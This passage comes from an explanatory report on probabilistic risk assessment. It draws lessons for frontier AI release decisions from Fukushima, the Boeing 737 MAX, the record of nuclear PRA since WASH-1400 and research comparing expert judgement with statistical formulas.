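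The flood caused common-cause failure on a very large scale. The plant had several layers of protection, each meant to make up for failures in the one before. But the pumps stood near the shore and the generators and electrical switchgear were in basements, so seawater disabled them together. In two of the reactors that melted down, it also disabled the batteries that powered the instruments and controls, so operators could not tell whether a vital cooling system was working. One emergency generator at Unit 6, which was cooled by air instead of seawater, survived and supplied enough power to save Units 5 and 6.

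The IAEA notes that in 1991 a corroded pipe leaked water into the room that held Unit 1's emergency power system. Despite this warning, the later risk analyses omitted flooding from inside the plant as well as from the sea.

TEPCO had a rough probability for the missing scenario. In a 2006 trial, its analysts estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at the site between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years. The company regarded this as a test of a method, not as a real frequency. If any such flood would have melted the cores, adding it to the PRA would have made the total between two and eleven times higher. Even the highest total, about one in 90,000 a year, might not have persuaded anyone to build a wall. The analysis needed both the missing scenario and a better estimate of how often it would occur.

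*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) accused TEPCO of using probability selectively. The company cited a low calculated probability of a large tsunami as a reason not to build defences, but it also put defences off by arguing that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to guide safety decisions about tsunamis. The regulator told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power because this was improbable, and then asked them to write the justification. The report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government.

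Japan has since corrected the omission. Its regulator now requires a PRA every five years, and the PRAs for the restarted plants studied in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) include earthquakes and tsunamis.

### Severity classes and the assumption about pilots

Aviation had a more developed system than Japan's nuclear industry, with numerical limits and a deterministic requirement side by side. Engineers sort each possible failure by its worst plausible effect, and each class has a limit on how often the failure may happen:

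| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may not cope reliably; a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. But the rule applies only to failures classified as catastrophic, and that classification depends on how someone expects the crew to respond.

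The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with an automatic trim function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. On each flight, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. On 29 October 2018, false readings from a vane activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

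Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure. Its engineers assumed that pilots would notice the tail moving, treat it like any other runaway of the trim system, and respond within about four seconds. The limit for a major failure allows ten such events a year in a fleet that flies a million hours annually. Crews would have to mishandle no more than one in 10,000 of these events to keep the resulting crashes below one per billion flight-hours.

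The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how pilots would respond. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that when Boeing checked its hazard classes in the simulator, it reproduced only the movement of the tail, although a faulty vane also shakes the control column and produces false speed and altitude warnings. Airline pilots could not have recognised MCAS by name, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

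### A design that changed after the analysis

MCAS originally worked only at high speed, moved the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees, and needed a second signal, from acceleration sensors, before it would act. Flight tests then showed a handling problem at low speed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and dropped the second signal, so a single faulty vane could activate it. MCAS could then move the tail again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

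The FAA later asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The panel's 2019 report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed, and had not adequately reviewed the assumptions behind them. Boeing also never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Different groups saw different pieces, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

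The House committee's documents show that in 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty vane could trigger MCAS. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have forced it to address that question. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by making it compare the two vanes and act only once each time the angle of attack rises too far.

### Fifteen more accidents

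After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway trim system. Its engineers also estimated the remaining risk in an analysis dated 3 December 2018, which projected about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or about one every three years, if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same kind of malfunction, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

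No rule required the FAA to ground the aircraft because of this estimate. The figure was also less alarming over a few months than over decades. It covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over some 45 years, and fewer than 400 were flying at the time. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft, the chance of another crash in the three months after the analysis was under 1%. An official who expected a software fix soon could have read the estimate as a reason to wait, rather than ignoring it.

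The 1% figure depended on another assumption about pilots. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chair, said at a 2019 hearing that the FAA's analysis assumed 99 out of 100 crews could cope with the malfunction. As far as anyone knew, only two crews had faced it by December 2018. One had crashed. The other, flying the same Lion Air aircraft the previous evening, had landed safely with a third pilot in the cockpit. If 99% of crews could cope, the chance of at least one crash in two such emergencies was about 2%. Two cases are very few, but they were the only real ones available, and they fit a much higher failure rate far better. The three-month risk rises to about 7% if one crew in ten fails, and to nearly 30% if half do.

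### What would have caught each fault

Better calculation is more likely to catch a wrong input than any other kind of fault. Boeing's four seconds and the FAA's 99% both came from judgement, and both could have been tested. Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the false alarms sounding. The FAA could have recalculated in minutes with 90% or 50%, and would have seen that the case for waiting depended almost entirely on a figure nobody had measured. TEPCO did run an equivalent test when it modelled the earthquake at a different place in the trench, and its estimate of the wave's height more than doubled.

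TEPCO's analysts may have added up the risks from internal events correctly, but better arithmetic would not have revealed a missing scenario. People with different knowledge had a better chance of noticing it. TEPCO's tsunami engineers knew that the sea could reach the buildings, but the PRAs came from groups at the plants whose work did not cover tsunamis. Outside reviewers could have connected the engineers' knowledge to the PRAs, and some came close. An IAEA mission in 2007 noted that Japan had no legal requirement to consider accidents worse than those its plants were built for, and suggested that the regulator make more use of PRA. The IAEA reports that no further effort followed.

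Insiders can easily miss that a safety analysis is out of date, because each change looks small to people who remember the one before. Someone whose job is to compare the system about to enter service with the one in the safety documents could find the problem without exceptional insight. An independent reviewer with the complete MCAS file could have done this in 2016, but the FAA, which was supposed to be that reviewer, had only fragments of the file. At Fukushima, TEPCO was reassessing the plant under seismic guidelines issued in 2006. According to the report of the National Diet of Japan's commission, the company moved its own deadline for finishing from June 2009 to January 2016.

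The failure to act on a warning is harder to remedy. TEPCO's engineers got both the calculation and the judgement right in 2008, but managers overruled them. Independent review was not enough either, since the FAA made its own estimate and still let the aircraft fly. It might have helped to decide in advance which result would trigger which action, and to give someone outside the company the power to enforce that decision. TEPCO, for example, could have been required to waterproof its generators within a year of any credible tsunami estimate above ground level. Such a rule would also force companies to spend money in response to estimates that turn out to be wrong, and in 2008 nobody could be sure that the estimate of 15.7 metres was right. Much less money would be wasted if the rule required watertight doors rather than a seawall or the grounding of a fleet.

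## The record of calculated risks in nuclear power

Nuclear power's record allows a test of how accurate risk calculations are in general, which accident reports can't provide. Analysts have published accident probabilities for reactors since the 1950s, and the world's plants have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. People who build risk models for AI cite this history as a precedent. It gives much stronger support for using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to find a plant's weak points than for the total probabilities that analysts calculate.

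### From a poll to a calculation

In 1957 a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated the toll of the worst reactor accidents. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the estimate as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC also polled experts on the likelihood of such accidents and arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

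Manufacturers soon reached similar numbers by multiplying failure rates. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts how General Electric estimated the risk of a catastrophe at its own reactors as one in a million in 1966. The company reasoned that a catastrophe required three subsystems to fail and that each failed about once in a hundred years, so it multiplied 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01. This calculation again assumes that the failures are independent.

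The AEC began a far more serious attempt in 1972. Some of its officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC's short history of the project. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and involved about 60 people. The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400.

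US commercial reactors of the kind Rasmussen's team studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a meltdown, so the team had none to learn from. They used event trees to define thousands of accident sequences and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The inputs were failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance staff make mistakes. To estimate deaths, the team analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible radioactivity releases, weather records and census data.

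The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. Most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The probability of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more soon afterwards was 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, and that of the worst accident in the study, with 3,300 such deaths, was about 1 in a billion. This last figure was a thousand times lower than the experts of 1957 had estimated for an accident with a similar number of deaths.

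The team estimated that the probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. In an executive summary written for the public, they said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. They conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the total risk much.

### The Lewis review

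Scientists and members of Congress attacked WASH-1400, especially its executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow.

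Many of the failure rates came from sparse data, and the team could not adequately quantify common-cause failures. Some of the statistical methods were wrong. The panel was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team claimed. Other faults made the estimate too high. Rasmussen's team had often adopted the pessimistic values that regulators use, and had made no allowance for operators improvising, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The calculations were so hard to follow that outside reviewers could not check them properly.

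Lewis, when asked about this on television, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. The study's defenders also conceded part of the point. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which sided with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, judged that the WASH-1400 average was probably 12 times too high and that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

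The panel nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. It did not object to subjective probabilities if the people supplying them had enough experience. Its example was horse racing, where the final odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. Bettors see thousands of results, however, while nobody in 1978 had seen a commercial reactor of this type melt down. One panel member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such calculation could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

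On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a policy statement that accepted the panel's findings. The commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Their staff could still use PRA to compare designs and rank accident sequences, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

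### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the normal flow of water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly believed that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the core melted, but the containment building held. According to figures from NRC staff in a later report on PRA, the plant released less than 1/200,000 as much radioactive iodine as Fukushima Daiichi did.

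WASH-1400 had pointed to this kind of accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues noted that the study had identified transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down), small leaks of coolant, and human error as important sources of risk. They complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not reflect this. The accident combined all three sources. By then the NRC had had these findings for more than three years, and had spent much of that time defending the study's estimate of total risk.

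Rasmussen's team had modelled a pressurised-water reactor from a different manufacturer, and the study did not describe the accident that was about to happen at Three Mile Island. At plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied Three Mile Island, the relief valve had already stuck open nine times, and the company had not told its customers. After a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that operators needed clearer instructions. Nobody acted on the warning, which came 13 months before the accident. The study also barely covered operators who misunderstand an accident and shut off equipment that is working. People who knew the Babcock & Wilcox plants therefore had information that would have improved the fault trees, which might in turn have helped them explain why a sticking valve was so dangerous.

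The Three Mile Island accident was evidence against the 1-in-20,000 figure but did not disprove it. US commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so at that rate the chance of a core melt was about 400/20,000, or 2%. If the true rate was at the top of the study's error band, 1 in 4,000, the chance was about 10%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study, but it compared the accident with the study's probability for a small release of radioactivity, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison with the figure for core melts.

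### Counting accidents

More years of operation make it possible to check calculated risks by dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. Raju counts eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima Daiichi. By then the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so the observed rate is 8/15,247, or about 1 in 1,900 per reactor-year. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents would have been 15,247/20,000 = 0.76.

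Other people count differently. The table below uses counts from Raju, the World Nuclear Association and NRC staff. Its last column tests the WASH-1400 figure. If accidents are independent and the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = T/20,000, and the chance of seeing at least N is

P(N or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!, summing over k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

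| What counts | N | T | Observed rate | Chance of N or more at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Melted fuel at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 700,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 12 |
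| US light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 1 in 6 |

The observed rates differ by a factor of about five, but the verdict on WASH-1400 runs from hopelessly wrong to perfectly plausible.

There is a dispute about how to count the three meltdowns at Fukushima. Raju counts them separately because all three reactors contribute to the years of operation, which is right for estimating how often a reactor melts down. But a single tsunami caused all three, so they were not independent, and counting them as one event, for a total of six, gives a fairer result in the last column.

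The record also depends on what counts as an accident. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, 50 kilograms of fuel melted, whereas WASH-1400 assumed that a core melt would eventually melt through the floor of the building. Core damage is less severe than core melt, so lists of damaged cores are a harsh test of the study. The Saint-Laurent and Chernobyl reactors also had graphite in their cores, a design that Rasmussen's team never examined. Advocates can also stretch the record in the study's favour. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, added US Navy reactors to the commercial ones and argued that the core-melt figure could not be too low. Lewis and colleagues had already questioned whether naval experience applied to power stations.

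NRC staff reject the worldwide rates for regulatory purposes because calculating them means treating reactors from different countries and decades as interchangeable. Calculated core-damage frequencies differ more than tenfold among US plants alone, and owners have changed their plants many times since Three Mile Island. The objection is reasonable but also very convenient, because anyone who divides the world's reactors finely enough will find groups that have never had an accident. Before 2011, Japanese operators could have dismissed Chernobyl on the same grounds. The staff do accept that a large gap between observed and calculated rates should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

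Even with an agreed count, the true rate remains uncertain because there have been so few accidents. For a worldwide count of six, NRC staff calculate a 90% interval from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,400 per reactor-year. For US light-water reactors, which have had one accident, the interval runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250, a factor of 80. The PRAs that the staff collected for 61 US reactors average about 1 in 20,000, which is well below the worldwide interval but inside the US one. The US record is therefore compatible with the calculated average, but also with a rate ten times higher.

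The staff call the match between that average and the 1975 figure largely a coincidence, although it looks like a vindication of WASH-1400, because the newer totals include fires, floods and earthquakes, which the older one did not quantify. The plants also improved in the meantime, which would help offset the added risks.

Waiting for more evidence won't settle the matter soon. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, one would need about 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 600 years with 100 reactors. Some researchers instead study lesser events, which are far more common. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies that rely on the industry's official severity scale. The larger sample makes the statistics more reliable, but someone must still judge how much one can infer from minor accidents about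 rare, severe ones.

### Claims of one in a million and below

Manufacturers give much lower figures for new designs. Raju lists core-damage frequencies of about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR, 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for a Russian reactor at Kudankulam in India. To test the Kudankulam figure, Raju first assumes that all accident rates are equally likely, then updates on the worldwide record. Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, the probability that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or less is 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju reports that the conclusion still holds if safety standards improved exponentially over time or varied greatly between regions.

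The calculation shows that past reactors were far less safe than that, but the vendors' figures are for designs that hardly anyone had operated. The industry still estimates the risk of new reactors as it did for old ones, by multiplying small probabilities. General Electric's one-in-a-million figure was for reactors of its own day, and the three that melted down at Fukushima were General Electric designs. By the time of the accident, reactors with similar containments had accumulated only about 1,900 reactor-years. A vendor with a similar figure today needs to explain why its analysts are less likely than General Electric's to have overlooked a common cause of failure.

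Raju also argues that the industry does not believe its own numbers, because it insists on legal protection from liability. If an accident costing $100 billion had a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year, the expected cost would be only $10,000 a year. But a company may reasonably refuse even a tiny chance of a bill that would bankrupt it, even if it trusts its estimates, which weakens Raju's argument.

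### What the error bars leave out

Although nobody can check the totals directly, engineers can check many of the inputs. NRC studies of operating records found that components failed at rates broadly in line with the values in PRAs. For whole safety systems, the records agreed reasonably well with the calculations in four of the five types compared, and there were too few data on the fifth. In early PRAs, analysts relied on expert judgement for the frequency of some initiating events, and those estimates turned out to be too pessimistic, unlike those of NASA's managers.

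The step from these inputs to a total is doubtful. In most of the full studies from the 1980s that NRC staff reviewed, the top of the 90% range was nearly ten times the bottom, or more. Those ranges usually cover only uncertainty in the inputs, such as a pump's failure rate. They leave out uncertainty about the model itself and risks the analysts excluded, including sabotage and ageing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, made a related criticism in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. It said analysts assumed that ageing caused no damage and that reactor vessels never failed, although the Yankee Rowe plant had been forced to close because the metal in its vessel was brittle. They also assumed that workers made fewer mistakes than operating records showed. The NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety defended PRA, but noted that the group had to work from summaries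 because the full analyses were not public, and wanted the NRC to make them easier to obtain. Lewis and colleagues had made much the same complaint about WASH-1400 two decades earlier.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculation is biased toward low figures because it cannot represent dependence between the event that starts an accident and the protections meant to stop it. The Fukushima tsunami exposed such a dependence. Analysts can add the dependences they think of, as they now do with tsunamis, so the bias comes from the ones they miss.

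Having several teams analyse the same plant shows how much a risk estimate depends on the analysts. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy ran exercises in which teams from different countries and organisations analysed the same reactor systems. Around 2000, the ASSURANCE project did the same with an ammonia store. In both programmes, competent teams produced frequencies for the same events that differed by a factor of ten or more. They had made different choices about which failures to include, how one failure leads to another and which data applied, and a single team's error bars don't reflect these differences. The spread doesn't show which team was right, and close agreement would not have proved much either, since every team might have overlooked the same thing.

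US regulators faced the same problem with earthquakes. A large NRC study in 1990 used two sets of estimates of how often strong shaking would occur, one from a government laboratory and one from the electricity industry's research institute. It reported the seismic results separately for each set instead of merging them.

### How regulators use the figures

In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely, wherever the methods and data were good enough, alongside its deterministic requirements. It asked analysts to be as realistic as practicable. If analysts deliberately inflate each risk to be cautious, they are unlikely to inflate them all equally, which distorts the ranking and can send money to the wrong repair. The advisory committee wanted officials to add any caution when they made the decision.

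Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, turned this policy into a procedure. It applies when a plant's owner wants to change something in the terms of its licence, such as how often staff test a pump or how long a backup generator may be out of service. The owner calculates the core-damage frequency before and after the change. The guidelines for the difference are roughly these:

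| Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats it |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Very small; the NRC will normally consider the change |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

The limits for large, early releases of radioactivity are ten times stricter. Even if a change meets the numerical limits, the plant must still comply with existing regulations unless the owner asks for an exemption. The change must also preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure or mistaken assumption leads directly to a release. It must keep adequate safety margins between what equipment has to withstand and what would break it. The owner must also monitor the results, so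 that staff find out if the pump they now test less often starts to fail more often.

Suppose a plant's operator wants to skip some tests, which would raise the plant's calculated frequency from 50 to 50.5 in a million. The increase is well under the first limit. If the tests are the only way to discover that two backup pumps share a fault, NRC staff can still refuse, because the low figure may depend on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. The guide also blurs the boundaries between its numerical regions so that nobody treats an increase of 0.9 in a million as safe and one of 1.1 in a million as dangerous.

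NRC staff explain that working with differences makes the procedure less sensitive to errors in the total. If analysts have left out a type of earthquake that would destroy the plant whatever the pumps did, the omission affects the before and after figures equally and cancels out. Leaving out an earthquake in which the pumps would have mattered causes an error in the difference. The test is therefore most reliable for changes whose effects the model covers well, and somebody has to judge whether a given change is one of them.

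The guide also compares the mean of the calculated frequency with the limits, so an owner who understands its plant poorly can do worse than one who understands it well, even if their median estimates are equal. In the staff's example, an analyst is 90% sure that a plant's frequency lies between 1 in a million and 100 in a million. The most likely value is 1.4 in a million and the median is 10 in a million, but the small chance of a very high frequency raises the mean to 27 in a million. The mean reflects only the uncertainty that analysts acknowledge, and Lewis and colleagues had found that Rasmussen's team understated its uncertainty.

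### Whether PRA made reactors safer

The best evidence that risk analysis improved safety comes from particular repairs. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor it analysed was a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water flow in only one direction. According to Lewis and colleagues, this problem had been dealt with by 1978 in the reactors that had it. In 1990 French analysts found that, under some conditions, core damage could be as likely while a reactor was shut down or at low power as at full power. The NRC then commissioned studies of these periods at two American plants, and analysts in many countries now include them in their risk estimates. Like the ranking of the Shuttle's tiles, these findings were useful whether or not the estimates of total risk were accurate.

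Analysts also learned a great deal from accidents. WASH-1400 gave the Browns Ferry fire only a cursory treatment, and detailed fire models appeared in PRAs only after engineers had worked through the fire's lessons. In that case analysts used PRA to apply a lesson from one plant to others, but the warning came from the fire itself.

The overall trend is harder to interpret. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports that the frequency of core damage in the United States fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. No American power reactor suffered core damage in those years, so this must be a fall in the estimated frequency. NRC staff report a smaller fall, from about one accident per century for a fleet of 100 reactors in the mid-1990s to one in two centuries some years later. They attribute it partly to changes in the plants and partly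 to better modelling, which lowered the estimate without making the reactors safer.

The plants changed for many reasons at once. After Three Mile Island, owners improved operator training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and began to share reports of faults that Babcock & Wilcox had once kept from its customers. Regulators tightened their rules, and staff gained decades of experience. PRA influenced only some of these changes, and nobody has a comparable group of reactors that went through the same years without it, so how much it contributed is unknown. The repaired check valves are much firmer evidence of its value than the falling average. They also show that PRA needs someone to act on its findings. The study that identified the valve problem had also identified small leaks and operator error, but the NRC had done too little about those by March 1979.

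## Experiments on human judgement and statistical rules

Nuclear regulators can check how often pumps fail, but there have been too few core melts to check the judgement of the people who supplied the less certain numbers. Psychologists have studied expert judgement in fields with hundreds of known outcomes, such as medical diagnosis and university grades, where they can test people and formulas on the same cases. The formulas usually do at least as well. But these studies could check every formula against known outcomes, and a company about to release a new AI model has no such record.

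### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting what a person will do: clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the case and draws a conclusion, and statistical prediction, in which someone puts a few facts into a fixed formula. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, and they wrote the paper together to find out where they disagreed.

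In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians' judgement, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas did better in 63 of them (46%) and the clinicians in 8 (6%), while the other 65 showed no difference. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. This evidence shows that formulas rarely do worse than experts, which is a weaker claim than that they do better. The formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. Most comparisons of this kind provide little information about whether the errors were missed cases or false alarms, a distinction that matters a great deal for a release decision.

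Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had objected in 1942 that you can learn nothing about an individual from the rate for a group. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending. That person is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes could tell which. An engineer might make the same objection about a rocket launch or the release of a new AI model. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered the objection in a 1989 paper with the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play just once would still choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five.

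### Why crude formulas do well

The main advantage of a formula is consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, without using the true diagnoses, and tested both the clinicians and the formulas on new cases. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time, whereas a person who sees the same case twice often gives different answers.

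The exact weights in a formula matter surprisingly little. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), calls a formula "improper" if nobody has worked out the best weights for it. An earlier talk by Dawes, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reviewed cases in which formulas with random weights outperformed both human judges and formulas of Goldberg's kind, provided each weight had the right sign. Harford's *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) retells Dawes's best-known example, a formula that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had a positive score.

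A little algebra shows why. Suppose two measures each predict an outcome, have the same spread, and correlate at 0.5 with each other. The best formula gives the first measure twice the weight of the second, but a lazy analyst simply adds them. The correlation between the two scores is

(2 + 1)(1 + 0.5) / √[(2² + 1² + 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.5) × 2(1 + 0.5)] = 4.5 / √21 ≈ 0.98.

The two formulas therefore rank almost all cases in the same order. The analyst still needs to know which measures to include and whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and that knowledge has to come from someone familiar with the subject.

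These results are weak support for probabilistic risk assessment, even though it also combines numbers by a fixed rule. Meehl's formulas predicted events that researchers could later observe, whereas most of the inputs to a new risk model are opinions that nobody has checked. The regression based on flight records for the Shuttle's O-rings is much more similar to Meehl's formulas. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs before it can replace judgement: a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The release of a frontier model does not meet at least three of these requirements, because no catastrophe has occurred to provide outcome data, there are few similar cases, and each new model changes the conditions. Smaller decisions may meet them all. For example, a company that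 has caught thousands of abusive accounts could reasonably use a formula to choose which new accounts to investigate.

Even a good formula can miss a rare, decisive fact. In the standard example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week but doesn't account for a broken leg, so anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it. However, clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", and their overall accuracy falls, according to Dawes, Faust and Meehl, as quoted by CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers. The cold on the morning of the Challenger launch was a real exception, since it was far outside anything in the flight record, and it called for caution. The NASA managers who set aside the record of rocket explosions, by contrast, had claimed an exception that made the risk seem lower. If a company let its engineers overrule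 a favourable estimate but never an unfavourable one, false exceptions would cause delays and lost sales but would not add to the danger.

### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Klein studied commanders of fire crews, who often sense that a building is about to collapse but can't say how they know. Other researchers interviewed nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in premature babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain their judgements at first, but when asked detailed questions about particular cases, they described a set of signs. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

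Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuitions should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* sets much the same conditions and adds that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable. Fire crews and nurses meet both conditions, but people who pick individual shares don't, because the price already reflects any useful public information. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, since intuitions without skill behind them feel just as convincing.

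Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and the predictions kept coming true because these examinations spread the disease.

A decision to release a frontier model meets neither condition well. A company makes only a few of these decisions a year, each about a model that differs from the last. If criminals use a model to plan an attack, the company may find out years later or never. If no attack comes, it can't tell whether the safeguards worked or nobody tried. An executive who has approved six releases without a disaster will probably feel surer about the seventh, much as NASA's managers did each time a Shuttle returned with eroded seals. Yet even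 if every release carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a company would get through six releases without one about 53% of the time.

Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Someone hired to break a model's safeguards may make dozens of attempts a day and learns within minutes whether each one has worked. If that person thinks a new filter is weak, the company should take the opinion seriously, even without a number attached. But the same person has had no such practice in judging whether an attack would end in an epidemic. A company that asks its staff "is this model safe?" gets a mix of both kinds of opinion, and would learn more by asking each person about the part they have practised.

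### The car that would not start

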